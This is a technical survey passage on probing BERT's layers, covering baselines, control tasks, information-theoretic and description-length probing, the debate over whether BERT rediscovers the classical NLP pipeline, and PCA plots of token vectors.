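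With two classes, a probe that labels every sentence irrelevant has a macro F1 of $p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of sentences that are irrelevant. This score is always below 0.5. It is 0.43 when three sentences in four are irrelevant, as in the passage about Emily, and 0.47 when nine in ten are. Because this baseline varies by dataset, the height of a supporting-facts curve means little without it, and van Aken and colleagues do not give the class proportions needed to calculate it.

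According to a footnote in the paper, the HotpotQA probe predicts only the majority class in the first five layers, and so reaches "a decent accuracy" without solving the task. Its macro F1 in those layers is below 0.5. These five scores reflect the proportion of irrelevant sentences, so they are not evidence that the layers separate relevant sentences from irrelevant ones. They also don't prove that the layers fail to separate them, because a probe trained on imbalanced data may predict only the majority class when the signal is present but weak.

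Tenney's papers use micro F1, which pools the decisions for all classes before computing the score, so common classes dominate. On entity labelling, where some of the 18 categories are rare, micro F1 can differ considerably from the measure van Aken uses. Van Aken's scores are therefore not directly comparable with Tenney's, even on the same data.

### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

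A good score may owe more to the words, the data or the probe than to the layer. Tenney and colleagues checked the first of these by training their probes on BERT's word-piece embeddings, without any context:

| Task | Embeddings only, micro F1 | Weighted sum of BERT-base layers, micro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Named entity labelling | 90.9 | 96.2 |
| Coreference | 74.9 | 90.2 |
| Relation classification | 57.4 | 82.0 |

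The embeddings alone are enough for most of the entity score. Context matters far more for relations, though some of that gain comes simply from knowing which words are in the sentence. For ELMo, a recurrent network that also produces a vector for each word in context, giving the probe this information recovered over 70% of the improvement on relations, since a word like "caused" often reveals the answer.

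*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested how much a probe can learn on its own. For part-of-speech tagging, its control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and keeps that tag for every occurrence of the word, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help here, so the probe has to memorise the tag for each word. A probe can also memorise tags in the real task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe can learn that "walk" is a verb from the word alone, without using its role in the sentence.

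Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, they found:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Perceptron, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Perceptron, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large perceptron was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task but learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its accuracy shows little about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most common way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the perceptron did slightly better on the control task than on the real one (93.0 against 92.3). But it scored 3.3 points higher than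 the simpler probe on the real task, so a strict preference for simple probes would miss some of what ELMo's vectors contain.

Memorisation also distorts comparisons between layers. A linear part-of-speech probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2) than on its second (96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer because the word's identity is easier to read there. BERT's vectors become less similar to their input tokens with depth, so memorisation could inflate a probe's accuracy on its lower layers too.

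The datasets make memorisation easier still. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) found that 70.5% of the OntoNotes entity test items, 36.6% of the coreference test items and 3.4% of the SemEval relation test items also occur in the training data with only one label. Van Aken's study uses all three collections. When they removed these items, accuracy fell further for BERT and RoBERTa encoders with random weights than for the trained ones in 11 of 17 datasets, including the entity data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra concluded that trained encoders contain more grammatical information than random ones, and that repeated test items had hidden much of the difference.

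*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe must learn a control task entirely by itself. The paper's probe scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The objection is sound, because random tags depend on word identity, and vectors that make identity easy to read also make the tags easy to learn. Low selectivity can therefore reflect the layer as well as the probe. Control tasks remain in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy.

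### Whether a layer can add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. If probing is meant to find out how much a vector $R$ reveals about a label $T$, the natural measure is mutual information, the uncertainty about the label minus what remains once the vector is known:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

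No one can compute this exactly, but a probe gives a lower bound. If $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss on the correct labels (its cross-entropy), then

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A better probe gives a tighter bound, so the researcher should always use the strongest one available. Hewitt and Liang ask whether the layer contains the structure or the probe has learned the task. On this view, these are not alternatives, because a probe can only learn the task from information in the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

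Their main result follows from the data-processing inequality, by which no computation can add information about something outside its input. BERT computes each layer from the text $S$ alone, so for every layer

$$I(T;H^{(\ell)}) \le I(T;S)$$

If different texts always produce different vectors, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, then layers 1 and 12 both contain exactly as much information about coreference as the raw sentence.

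An edge probe uses only the vectors at the marked positions. At layer 0, the vector at "it" contains nothing about "Disney", but the first attention step can add information from other positions. Pimentel and colleagues assume that even a single token's vector is unique to its sentence and position. If this holds from layer 1 upwards, the vector at "it" determines the whole sentence in each of those layers, so a coreference curve that climbs between layers 1 and 12 cannot be due to an increase in information.

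Pimentel and colleagues also compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. BERT yielded more information than fastText about part of speech in only five of eleven languages. It yielded more about dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, in all eleven, but the gain was at most 12% of the total uncertainty. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot contain less information than the word alone. The estimated gain for part of speech was negative in the other six languages because the probes had too little data to extract everything. Even a deliberately strong probe therefore partly measures how hard the information is to extract.

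### Measuring ease of extraction

The usual reply to this objection is that probes measure how easily information can be extracted, which matters because the answer head can use information only in a suitable form. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a reasonable aim, but argue that researchers had not defined ease properly and that counting a probe's layers was too crude a measure.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) scores a layer by how few bits it takes to send the labels to someone who has only the token vectors. If the sender and receiver both have a trained probe that assigns probability $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ to label $y_i$ given vector $x_i$, the labels take $-\sum_i \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$ bits. But the receiver does not have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it. A layer scores well if a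 simple probe, or one trained on little data, can predict the labels.

One way to include this cost is an online code. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without any model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both sides train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue:

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1} \sum_{i=t_j+1}^{t_{j+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_j}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

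Here $S$ is the number of blocks and $\theta_j$ is the probe's parameters after training on the first $t_j$ labels. Voita and Titov began with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount at each step. A probe that learns quickly produces a short code. Their alternative, a variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's parameters and allows less precision for those that matter little.

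On ELMo's layer 0, a standard probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The variational code sensibly favoured the real tags, with a description length of 163 kilobits against 267 for the random ones. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight cases, but description length was always shorter for the real ones. Changing the random seed also changed how ELMo's two upper layers ranked by accuracy, but not how they ranked by description length.

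On edge-probing tasks, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above layer 0 were random. Coreference accuracy at the first layer was 92.9% for the trained network and 90.7% for the random one. The online code took 51 and 65 kilobits respectively to send the labels, compared with about 208 without a model. At the second layer, the online code was still shorter for the trained network (55 against 65), but the variational code was slightly longer (56.8 against 54.3). Voita and Titov present the two methods as agreeing, and they do for most tasks, but a researcher should report both for coreference. Ray Choudhury and Kalra consider these codes unnecessary, since ordinary probes separate trained encoders from random ones once the repeated test items are removed.

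### Controls missing from the 2019 study

van Aken and colleagues report no control task or selectivity, no randomly initialised BERT and no description length. Hewitt and Liang's paper appeared only two months before the conference that published the study, and description-length probing came the following year. Random encoders were already an established baseline, and Tenney and colleagues had used one for ELMo. Van Aken's probe was also a two-layer perceptron, a type that can memorise a great deal unless its hidden layer is very small.

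The study also ran its probes on BERT models without question-answering training. The probe and the data are the same for both kinds of model, so any difference between their curves must come from the vectors, though it may not reflect the property the task is named after. Comparing layers within one model is less reliable, because the probe may be using word identity, which becomes harder to read in deeper layers. Entity labelling is most at risk of this problem, because its word-only baseline is strong and a large share of its test items are repeated.

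For supporting facts, the more likely shortcut is sentence position. Ray Choudhury and Kalra cite earlier work showing that in SQuAD and HotpotQA the answer is often in the first sentence of the context. A probe that learned to favour first sentences could therefore beat the majority-class baseline without detecting relevance, and a control task that assigns random labels to words would not reveal this.

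*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that tests whether probes detect more than position. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state into another run of a model succeeds, which happens more often with states from early positions. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so the shuffled labels keep the same relationship to position as the real ones. The real probes still beat the shuffled ones by an average AUROC of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The same test on SQuAD would shuffle the relevance labels among first sentences, then among second sentences, and so on. If van Aken's probes still beat the shuffled versions, they would be detecting more than a sentence's place in the passage.

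## Which properties appear at which layer

Before neural networks became standard, language-processing software was usually a pipeline in which one program tagged each word's part of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones labelled names, who did what to whom, and which expressions referred to the same thing. In 2019, two groups of researchers probed BERT and concluded that its layers follow roughly this order, from surface form through syntax to meaning. Surface properties do seem to come first, but the evidence that syntax comes before meaning is weaker and depends on the measure and on which tasks count as semantic.

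### Eight tasks on BERT-large

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney and colleagues ran edge probes for eight tasks on the 24-layer BERT-large, without fine-tuning it. Van Aken's study also uses three of these tasks: entities, coreference and relations. The other five were parts of speech, constituents (phrases such as noun phrases), dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and proto-roles, which rate a participant on separate properties such as whether it acted deliberately. For each task, they used the cumulative gains to calculate the expected layer and the learned weights to calculate the centre of gravity.

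Tenney and colleagues report the same order on both measures: parts of speech first, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. But the measures place these properties at different layers. For many tasks, the largest gains come in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights are concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, because simple statistics can predict the right label for many examples. In their development data, 89% of part-of-speech tags are already correct at layer 0, before any vector contains context. The highest weights tend to fall on or just above the last layers that still improve the score, presumably because the vectors there also work for the hard cases.

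Some tasks have no clear place in the sequence. For relations and proto-roles, the weights are close to equal, and the probes improve gradually across nearly all layers. Entity probes label many examples correctly at layer 1 but keep improving in much higher layers, perhaps because some distinctions are finer, such as whether a name refers to an organisation or a country. In BERT-base, the tasks appear in the same general order and at about the same relative depth.

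The order holds only on average. Tenney and colleagues examined how BERT-base processes a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". With only the lower layers, the entity probe labels "toronto" as a place. With higher layers included, the role probe identifies "toronto" as the thing that was "smoked", or beaten, and the entity probe then switches to organisation, meaning the sports team. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first treat "today" as a date, then "china today" as the name of a television network.

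Tenney and colleagues think that in the Toronto example BERT uses information about roles to correct an earlier decision about the entity. But the example shows only when the labels change. A separately trained probe produces each label, and both changes could come from a third source, such as the word "playoffs". They also chose their examples from sentences with at least two annotations on which the probes were unsure, so the examples show that the order can vary but not how often it does.

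### Ten tasks on whole sentences

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, reached a similar conclusion with different tasks. They probed one layer of BERT-base at a time, using the CLS vector to answer questions about the whole sentence. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Best score | Layer 12 |
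|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9 | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Presence of particular words | surface | 24.9 | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 35.9 | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | syntactic | 63.6 | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Two adjacent words swapped | syntactic | 50.3 | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Tense | semantic | 82.2 | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
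| Number of the subject | semantic | 77.6 | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
| Number of the object | semantic | 76.7 | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| A noun or verb replaced at random | semantic | 49.9 | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Two joined clauses swapped | semantic | 53.9 | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues place surface features in BERT's lower layers, syntactic features in the middle and semantic features at the top, but only the surface tasks are clearly separate from the others. Both surface tasks peak by layer 4 and then decline. At layer 12, a BERT with random weights scores 90.9 on sentence length and the trained model scores 69.5, so training has made sentence length harder to recover from that layer. The peak layers of the syntactic and semantic tasks overlap, and only one semantic task peaks at the top. Some peaks are also nearly flat. The tense score varies by only 0.3 points between layers 6 and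 11, so it matters little which of those layers scores highest.

The layer at which a property appears can also depend on how researchers measure it. Jawahar and colleagues clustered vectors for short phrases and compared the clusters with the phrases' grammatical types. Agreement was highest at layer 1, at 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fell to 0.19 by layer 12. Phrase type is a syntactic property too, but by this measure it appears most strongly at the bottom of the network.

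Their test of subject-verb agreement gives better evidence that depth matters, because difficult sentences need many more layers than easy ones. They masked the verb and trained a probe on the vector at its position to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. The task is harder when nouns of the opposite number stand between the subject and the verb, as "cabinet" does in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". With no such noun, accuracy was 90.9% at layer 1 and peaked at 95.7% at layer 8. With one, it rose from 40.4% at layer 1 to 75.7% at layer 8. With four, it rose from 20.0% at layer 1 to a peak of 48.9% at layer 9. Guessing would give 50%, so accuracy below that means the nouns in between were misleading the probe.

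### Entities, coreference and relations in van Aken's study

Van Aken and colleagues compared three of these properties in BERT models with and without question-answering training. Entity labelling improves first, while coreference and relation classification reach their best scores in later layers. The pattern is the same in BERT-base and BERT-large. Van Aken and colleagues cite this pattern as support for the second of their four phases, in which BERT connects entities with their mentions and attributes.

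None of the three tasks is syntactic, so the curves cannot test the whole pipeline claim. The order of the tasks could also result from differences in how much context each one needs. Tenney's earlier probes needed little context for entities and much more for relations, so we would expect entities to come first even if BERT had no stage devoted to them. The curves are good evidence that some labels become readable at earlier layers than others, but not that a particular layer performs coreference.

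### A statistical test of the pipeline

Both 2019 papers judged the order mainly by looking at the results. Niu, Lu and Penn tested it statistically in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022). They compared Tenney's eight tasks with the pipeline order, which runs from parts of speech to relations. The centre of gravity correlated weakly with this order (r = 0.319, p = 0.44), but the expected layer correlated strongly (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005).

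The correlation of 0.319 is based on eight tasks, and its usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so a strong underlying relationship cannot be ruled out. Niu and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends heavily on their reasons for rejecting the expected layer.

Their main reason is that the most semantic tasks have no particular location. The expected layer is an average, and it can be high simply because the gains are spread out. Suppose that a task gets half its gain from layer 1 and the rest in equal parts from layers 2 to 24. Its expected layer is

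$$0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 13 = 7$$

If a harder task gains equally from all 24 layers, its expected layer is 12.5, even though no layer near 12 has any special role in the task. This number is higher than an easier task's only because fewer examples were solved at the start.

Tenney's data fit this explanation. The gain peaks in the first four layers for every task, and in the first layer for six of the eight. Niu and colleagues also measured how far each task's gains were from an even spread, and this distance correlated strongly with the pipeline order (r = −0.869, p = 0.005). Tasks later in the pipeline have more evenly spread gains, so their expected layers would be higher even if BERT processed all the tasks in parallel.

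Niu and colleagues also object that averaging layer numbers is a mistake because they are ordinal, giving an order but not distances. This objection seems less convincing, because a layer number counts the blocks a vector has passed through, and an average number of blocks is meaningful even if some blocks do more than others. To avoid averages, they ranked the layers by their gains and compared the ranking with depth. This measure also correlated with the pipeline order (r = −0.793, p = 0.02), though less strongly than the spread did. They call the pipeline claim inconclusive because the same results would fit a BERT with surface, syntactic and semantic information side by side throughout its layers.

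### Syntax against meaning in Jawahar's data

Niu and colleagues then compared the best layer for each of Jawahar's tasks with the order surface, syntactic, semantic. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of tasks. With $C$ pairs in the expected order and $D$ in the reverse order, the version that allows for ties is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_g)(N - T_\ell)}}$$

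where $N$ is the number of pairs, $T_g$ is the number of pairs within the same group, and $T_\ell$ is the number that share a best layer. For all ten tasks, this gives

$$\tau = \frac{24 - 3}{\sqrt{(45 - 14)(45 - 5)}} = 0.596$$

Much of this comes from the two surface tasks, which peak below all eight others, so they account for 16 of the 24 correctly ordered pairs. Without them, 8 pairs are in the expected order, 3 are reversed and 4 are tied, and the correlation falls to 0.269. When Niu and colleagues instead assigned each task a different layer, choosing the assignment with the best combined accuracy, removing the surface tasks lowered the correlation from 0.455 to 0.049.

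But the result depends on how the tasks are labelled. A reviewer pointed out that tense, subject number and object number are arguably grammatical properties, and Niu and colleagues agreed. With the surface tasks excluded, moving these three tasks to the syntactic group raises the correlation from 0.269 to 0.60. That would support the pipeline, but it leaves only two semantic tasks, the replaced word and the swapped clauses. Ten tasks are too few to settle the question when relabelling three of them changes the correlation this much.

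### GridLoc

Niu and colleagues also designed a new probe, GridLoc, to find out which tokens matter as well as which layers. Tenney's probe learns one set of layer weights for all sentences, but GridLoc calculates new weights for each one. It first runs a recurrent network over the token vectors of layer $\ell$ and gives every token a weight:

$$a^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(w_{\text{token}} \cdot \mathrm{RNN}(H^{(\ell)})\big), \qquad r^{(\ell)} = \sum_i a_i^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

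This produces one vector $r^{(\ell)}$ per layer. GridLoc then weights the layers in the same way and passes their sum to a small classifier:

$$b_\ell = \frac{\exp(w_{\text{layer}} \cdot r^{(\ell)})}{\sum_m \exp(w_{\text{layer}} \cdot r^{(m)})}, \qquad r = \sum_\ell b_\ell\, r^{(\ell)}$$

Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on Jawahar's ten tasks with BERT-base, using 20 random seeds and recording the weights at each of 30 epochs, which gave 600 measurements per task. The top layer's correlation with the pipeline order was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 for the syntactic and semantic tasks alone, which agrees with their reanalysis of Jawahar's data. The large number of measurements makes this result look firmer than it is. The 30 epochs of a run are not independent, and in the run they show, the weights settled only after about epoch 15. There are also still only ten tasks, with the same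 disputed labels.

GridLoc's layer weights vary considerably across sentences, and the amount of variation can depend on the random seed. In six of the ten tasks, the position of the highest-weighted layer has a standard deviation of at least one layer across sentences, and for tense it is 2.4 layers. On the task of detecting swapped words, this standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another. So a single trained probe is weak evidence for placing a property at layer 6 instead of layer 8.

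The token weights are more stable. For most sentences, the highest weight falls on the same token in every layer, usually one with an obvious link to the property. GridLoc gives most weight to the verb, or a piece of it such as "##ed", when detecting tense, to the subject noun for subject number, and to the conjunction joining the clauses for swapped clauses. Niu and colleagues conclude that position explains where BERT holds a property better than layer depth does. They measured the variation across layers, but their evidence for stability across positions is mainly plots of example sentences, so the comparison is less precise than it could be. The result still gives some support to van Aken's method of following individual tokens.

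The exception is tree depth, for which GridLoc gives the most weight to different tokens at different layers. Prepositions receive their highest weight at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. The classical pipeline handles parts of speech in a single step, but here they are spread over several layers. Niu and colleagues do not know how this helps to predict tree depth.

GridLoc's weights are attention weights, so the earlier dispute about whether attention weights explain a model applies to them too. Niu and colleagues side with the view that attention is generally a good indicator of importance, but their reanalysis of the 2019 results does not depend on that view.

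### Typical sentences and unusual ones

An average score can hide a change in a minority of sentences. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained a probe to tell subjects from objects. The words alone make the roles easy to guess in "The chef chopped the onion", but only the word order reveals them in "The onion chopped the chef".

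One study trained a separate probe on each layer of BERT-base to tell subjects from objects, using 864 of each from ordinary text. It then split the test nouns into typical ones, whose role a probe could guess correctly from the context-free word vector, and atypical ones, whose role that probe got wrong. For typical nouns, the probes did well from layer 0 upwards. For atypical nouns, probes on the early layers predicted the word's usual role, and the correct role became readable only after the middle of the network. Most nouns are typical, so average accuracy over all nouns is high at every layer and hides this change.

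To check that word order was responsible, Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped the subject and object in real sentences. In the higher layers, the probes correctly classified the same noun as a subject in one version and an object in the other. They also shuffled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, and trained new probes on them. The new probes performed near chance on the atypical nouns. Approximate word order was evidently not enough, so BERT must have used the exact order. The results for GPT-2 were similar.

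This fits well with Jawahar's agreement test. In both, early layers are enough when the words or their nearest neighbours suggest the right answer, but later layers are needed when those cues are misleading. The subject's role is syntactic information, so syntax can become readable early or late depending on the sentence.

Meaning can also appear early. In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) tested whether a word's vector reveals its meaning in context, such as whether "Apple" is an organisation or a food. They trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each of 34 such classes. The scores rose with depth, to an F1 of almost 85%, and levelled off near the top. Context made the biggest difference in the lower layers, with an improvement of 4 points between layers 0 and 1. Five words on either side were mostly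 enough. Averaging ordinary word vectors over the whole sentence worked better than BERT's layers 0 and 1 but worse than layer 2 and above. BERT can often choose between two senses early because a nearby word such as "juice" is enough to identify the right one.

### How the choice of labels moves a task

Linguists often disagree about how to label the same property, and Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, found that the choice of labelling scheme can change which layers a probe uses. They compared three schemes for semantic roles. In "John gave Mary a book", PropBank gives John and the book numbered roles, while VerbNet uses general names such as Agent and Recipient. FrameNet's roles are specific to a kind of situation, such as Buyer and Seller in a purchase. The English data had 5 PropBank, 23 VerbNet and 189 FrameNet roles, all marked on the same sentences.

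Kuznetsov and Gurevych probed multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model trained on 104 languages, and gave each probe one set of layer weights for the verb and another for the participant. For the participant, the probes for all three role-labelling schemes (PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet) relied mainly on the layers that a dependency probe uses. For the verb, the PropBank probe used these layers again, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied on the lower layers that probes use to identify the word itself. VerbNet and FrameNet assign roles according to groups of verbs with related meanings, so their probes need information that identifies the verb.

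Of the three, PropBank is the closest to syntax, and FrameNet's labels depend most on meaning. On the verb's side, FrameNet's probe used lower layers, although we would expect higher ones from the pipeline claim. Annotators first labelled the German texts in FrameNet's style, and others later converted the labels to PropBank's format. The German PropBank probe behaved like the VerbNet and FrameNet probes, probably because its labels still followed the groups of verbs.

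This matters for the pipeline claim because Tenney's semantic roles use PropBank labels, and roles labelled in other ways may not come after syntax. Kuznetsov and Gurevych still found the broad order in both languages, with word-level tasks relying on low layers and judging whether one sentence follows logically from another relying on high ones.

### Dutch and multilingual BERT

de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the layer comparison in Dutch. They probed BERTje, a BERT trained only on Dutch, and multilingual BERT for parts of speech, dependencies, names and coreference. Both had roughly the order that Tenney reported for English. Multilingual BERT's learned weights always peaked at an earlier layer than BERTje's, so even models of the same size and design can place the same task at different heights. For parts of speech and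 dependencies, encyclopaedia articles and news text gave almost the same curves.

de Vries and colleagues then looked at individual tags. They trained a part-of-speech probe on each of the 13 layers of both models (including layer 0), and all 26 probes were right on 85% of the test words. The other 1,720 words revealed quite different histories. Scores for function words such as pronouns and determiners rose for about six layers and then stayed level. Verbs continued to improve for longer than nouns did, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers.

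Some words were labelled correctly at one layer, incorrectly at a later one, and correctly again after that. The BERTje probes on layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 labelled the adjective "Duitstalig" (German-speaking) as a proper noun, but the probes below and above these layers labelled it correctly. A tag can therefore disappear from a layer for reasons that the average score does not show.

De Vries and colleagues suggest that the top layers favour information that helps BERT predict the original token over more general categories. Jawahar's results slightly support this. The score for detecting particular words falls from 69.8 at layer 4 to 42.8 at layer 11, then rises to 49.1 at layer 12, so the last layer seems to make some word information easier to recover, at least from the CLS vector.

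### Newer encoders and decoders

Parts of the pattern recur in newer models, despite large changes in design since BERT. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models in six languages, from BERT and DeBERTa to text-generating models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They tested for each word's lexeme (the dictionary word, so "walk" and "walked" count as the same) and its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

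In English, a linear probe identified the lexeme with 80 to 100% accuracy in the early layers and less accurately in deeper ones. The decline was steepest in the encoders, while large text-generating models retained more lexeme information. Accuracy for inflection stayed at about 90 to 100% in every layer. The contrast was greatest in Turkish, where lexeme accuracy fell from 95% to 25% but inflection accuracy remained at about 80 to 90%.

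Although inflection is part of grammar, probes can detect it before the middle layers in all of these models. Jawahar's tense score, by comparison, rises from 82.2 to 90.0. The difference probably comes from which token each probe reads. Li and Subramani used the last piece of the inflected word, which may be an ending such as "ed", while Jawahar used CLS, which has to collect the information from elsewhere in the sentence. The choice of token again seems to matter at least as much as the layer.

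Li and Subramani also used random control labels. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection but near zero for the lexeme, so they attribute much of the early lexeme accuracy to surface correlations. The low selectivity does not necessarily undermine the finding that lexeme accuracy declines with depth, because vectors that identify a word also make its random label easy to learn. A more serious problem is that there are far more lexemes than inflections, which may make the lexeme task harder in every layer.

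These tests concern single words, so they cannot show whether syntax comes before meaning. Li and Subramani cite two studies of text-generating models that bear on that question. A 2024 study found that GPT-2 captures syntactic structure in the first third of its layers, and that properties linking syntax to meaning are harder to read. A 2025 study found that models such as Llama and OLMo move from surface features to abstract ones in the early to middle layers, which Li and Subramani take to be earlier than in older models. Both findings are compatible with a loose version of the pipeline.

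In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) asked which layer's vectors work best when another program uses them. They tested every layer of several models, including BERT, Pythia, Llama 3 and Mamba, on 32 tasks such as classifying and grouping texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

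A text-classification task can draw on words, grammar and meaning at once, so this result does not test linguistic order. But it suggests that the decline in the upper layers in Jawahar's and de Vries's results is not peculiar to BERT. Skean and colleagues explain the decline in much the same way, arguing that the last layer can become too specialised for the training objective. A property may therefore be strongest in a middle layer because the upper layers are preparing the output, and not because it belongs in the middle of a linguistic hierarchy.

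### What survives of the pipeline

The best-supported version of the claim is that labels a probe can predict from the word itself are readable at layer 0, while labels that depend on the rest of the sentence become readable in later layers, especially when the word or its neighbours suggest the wrong answer. This follows from BERT's design, since layer 0 contains no context and each layer adds another round of attention. The need for context also explains why, on average, surface properties tend to appear first, then syntax, then meaning, as semantic tasks often need more context than syntactic ones.

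The stricter claim, that BERT has separate stages for syntax and meaning, has much less support. To test it, researchers would have to compare syntactic and semantic decisions that are equally hard to guess from the words and depend on equally distant context. If syntax still came first, difficulty could no longer explain the order. None of the comparisons above controls for both factors. Until one does, the order of van Aken's entity, coreference and relation curves is better read as ranking the tasks by how much context they need than as showing a sequence of operations.

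## Projecting a layer's token vectors with principal component analysis

A probe can find only properties that a researcher has thought of and labelled, whereas a plot needs no labels and can reveal groupings that nobody was looking for. But a token vector in BERT-base has 768 coordinates and a plot has two, so plotting discards most differences between tokens. Van Aken and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and these are not always the ones that matter for the answer.

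### How PCA makes a plot

The researcher runs one question and its passage through the model and takes the $n$ token vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$ at one layer, leaving out the padding that fills up short inputs. The next step is to subtract the mean vector $\mu$ and compute the covariance matrix:

$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - \mu)(h_i - \mu)^\top$$

For any direction $u$ of length 1, the variance of the vectors along it is $u^\top C u$. The first principal component $u_1$ is the direction with the largest variance, and the second, $u_2$, is the best direction at right angles to it. They are the eigenvectors of $C$ with the two largest eigenvalues, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and each eigenvalue equals the variance along its direction. Token $i$ goes on the plot at

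$$\big(u_1 \cdot (h_i - \mu),\; u_2 \cdot (h_i - \mu)\big)$$

The explained variance is the share of the total spread that these two directions retain:

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Van Aken and colleagues limited SQuAD and bAbI inputs to 384 tokens. Centring makes the vectors add up to zero, so 384 of them span at most 383 of the 768 dimensions. With so few vectors, PCA finds directions of above-average variance even in noise. If random vectors had equal variance in every coordinate, two directions fixed in advance would retain 0.26% of the total variance. The two directions chosen by PCA would retain about 1.5% with 384 vectors and about 6% with 50, roughly the length of the passage about Emily.

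Projection can shorten the distance between two token vectors but never lengthen it, so a gap on the plot is better evidence than a cluster. Tokens that are far apart on the plot are at least that far apart in the layer, but tokens that appear close together may be far apart in the directions that PCA dropped.

### Why the study used PCA

BERT can rearrange its vector space at every layer, and there is no reference for what a position in that space means. Van Aken and colleagues therefore interpreted the distances between token vectors as signs of semantic relations. They tried three methods of reducing the vectors to two dimensions, each of which treats distance differently.

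The first, t-SNE, converts distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then arranges the points on the plane to match those probabilities. It tends to keep neighbours together, but the sizes of groups and the gaps between them mean little. The result also depends on a setting for neighbourhood size, and often on a random starting arrangement.

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose coordinates are statistically independent. It usually begins by rescaling the data to have equal variance in every retained direction, which changes the distances between points. If the user requests two components, common ICA software first reduces the data to the first two principal components, so the ICA plot is a stretched and rotated version of the PCA plot.

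Two good reasons to prefer PCA are that it gives the same plot every time (apart from flips) and that plotted distances have a simple relationship to the real ones. Van Aken and colleagues give a different reason, that it produced the most distinct clusters. When researchers plot the same vectors in several ways and keep the plot with the clearest groups, some of the clarity comes from the selection. The team could have avoided this by choosing the method in advance, or by choosing it on one set of examples and presenting others. The 2019 paper reports no measure of how distinct the clusters were, though the k-means check in the full space offers some protection.

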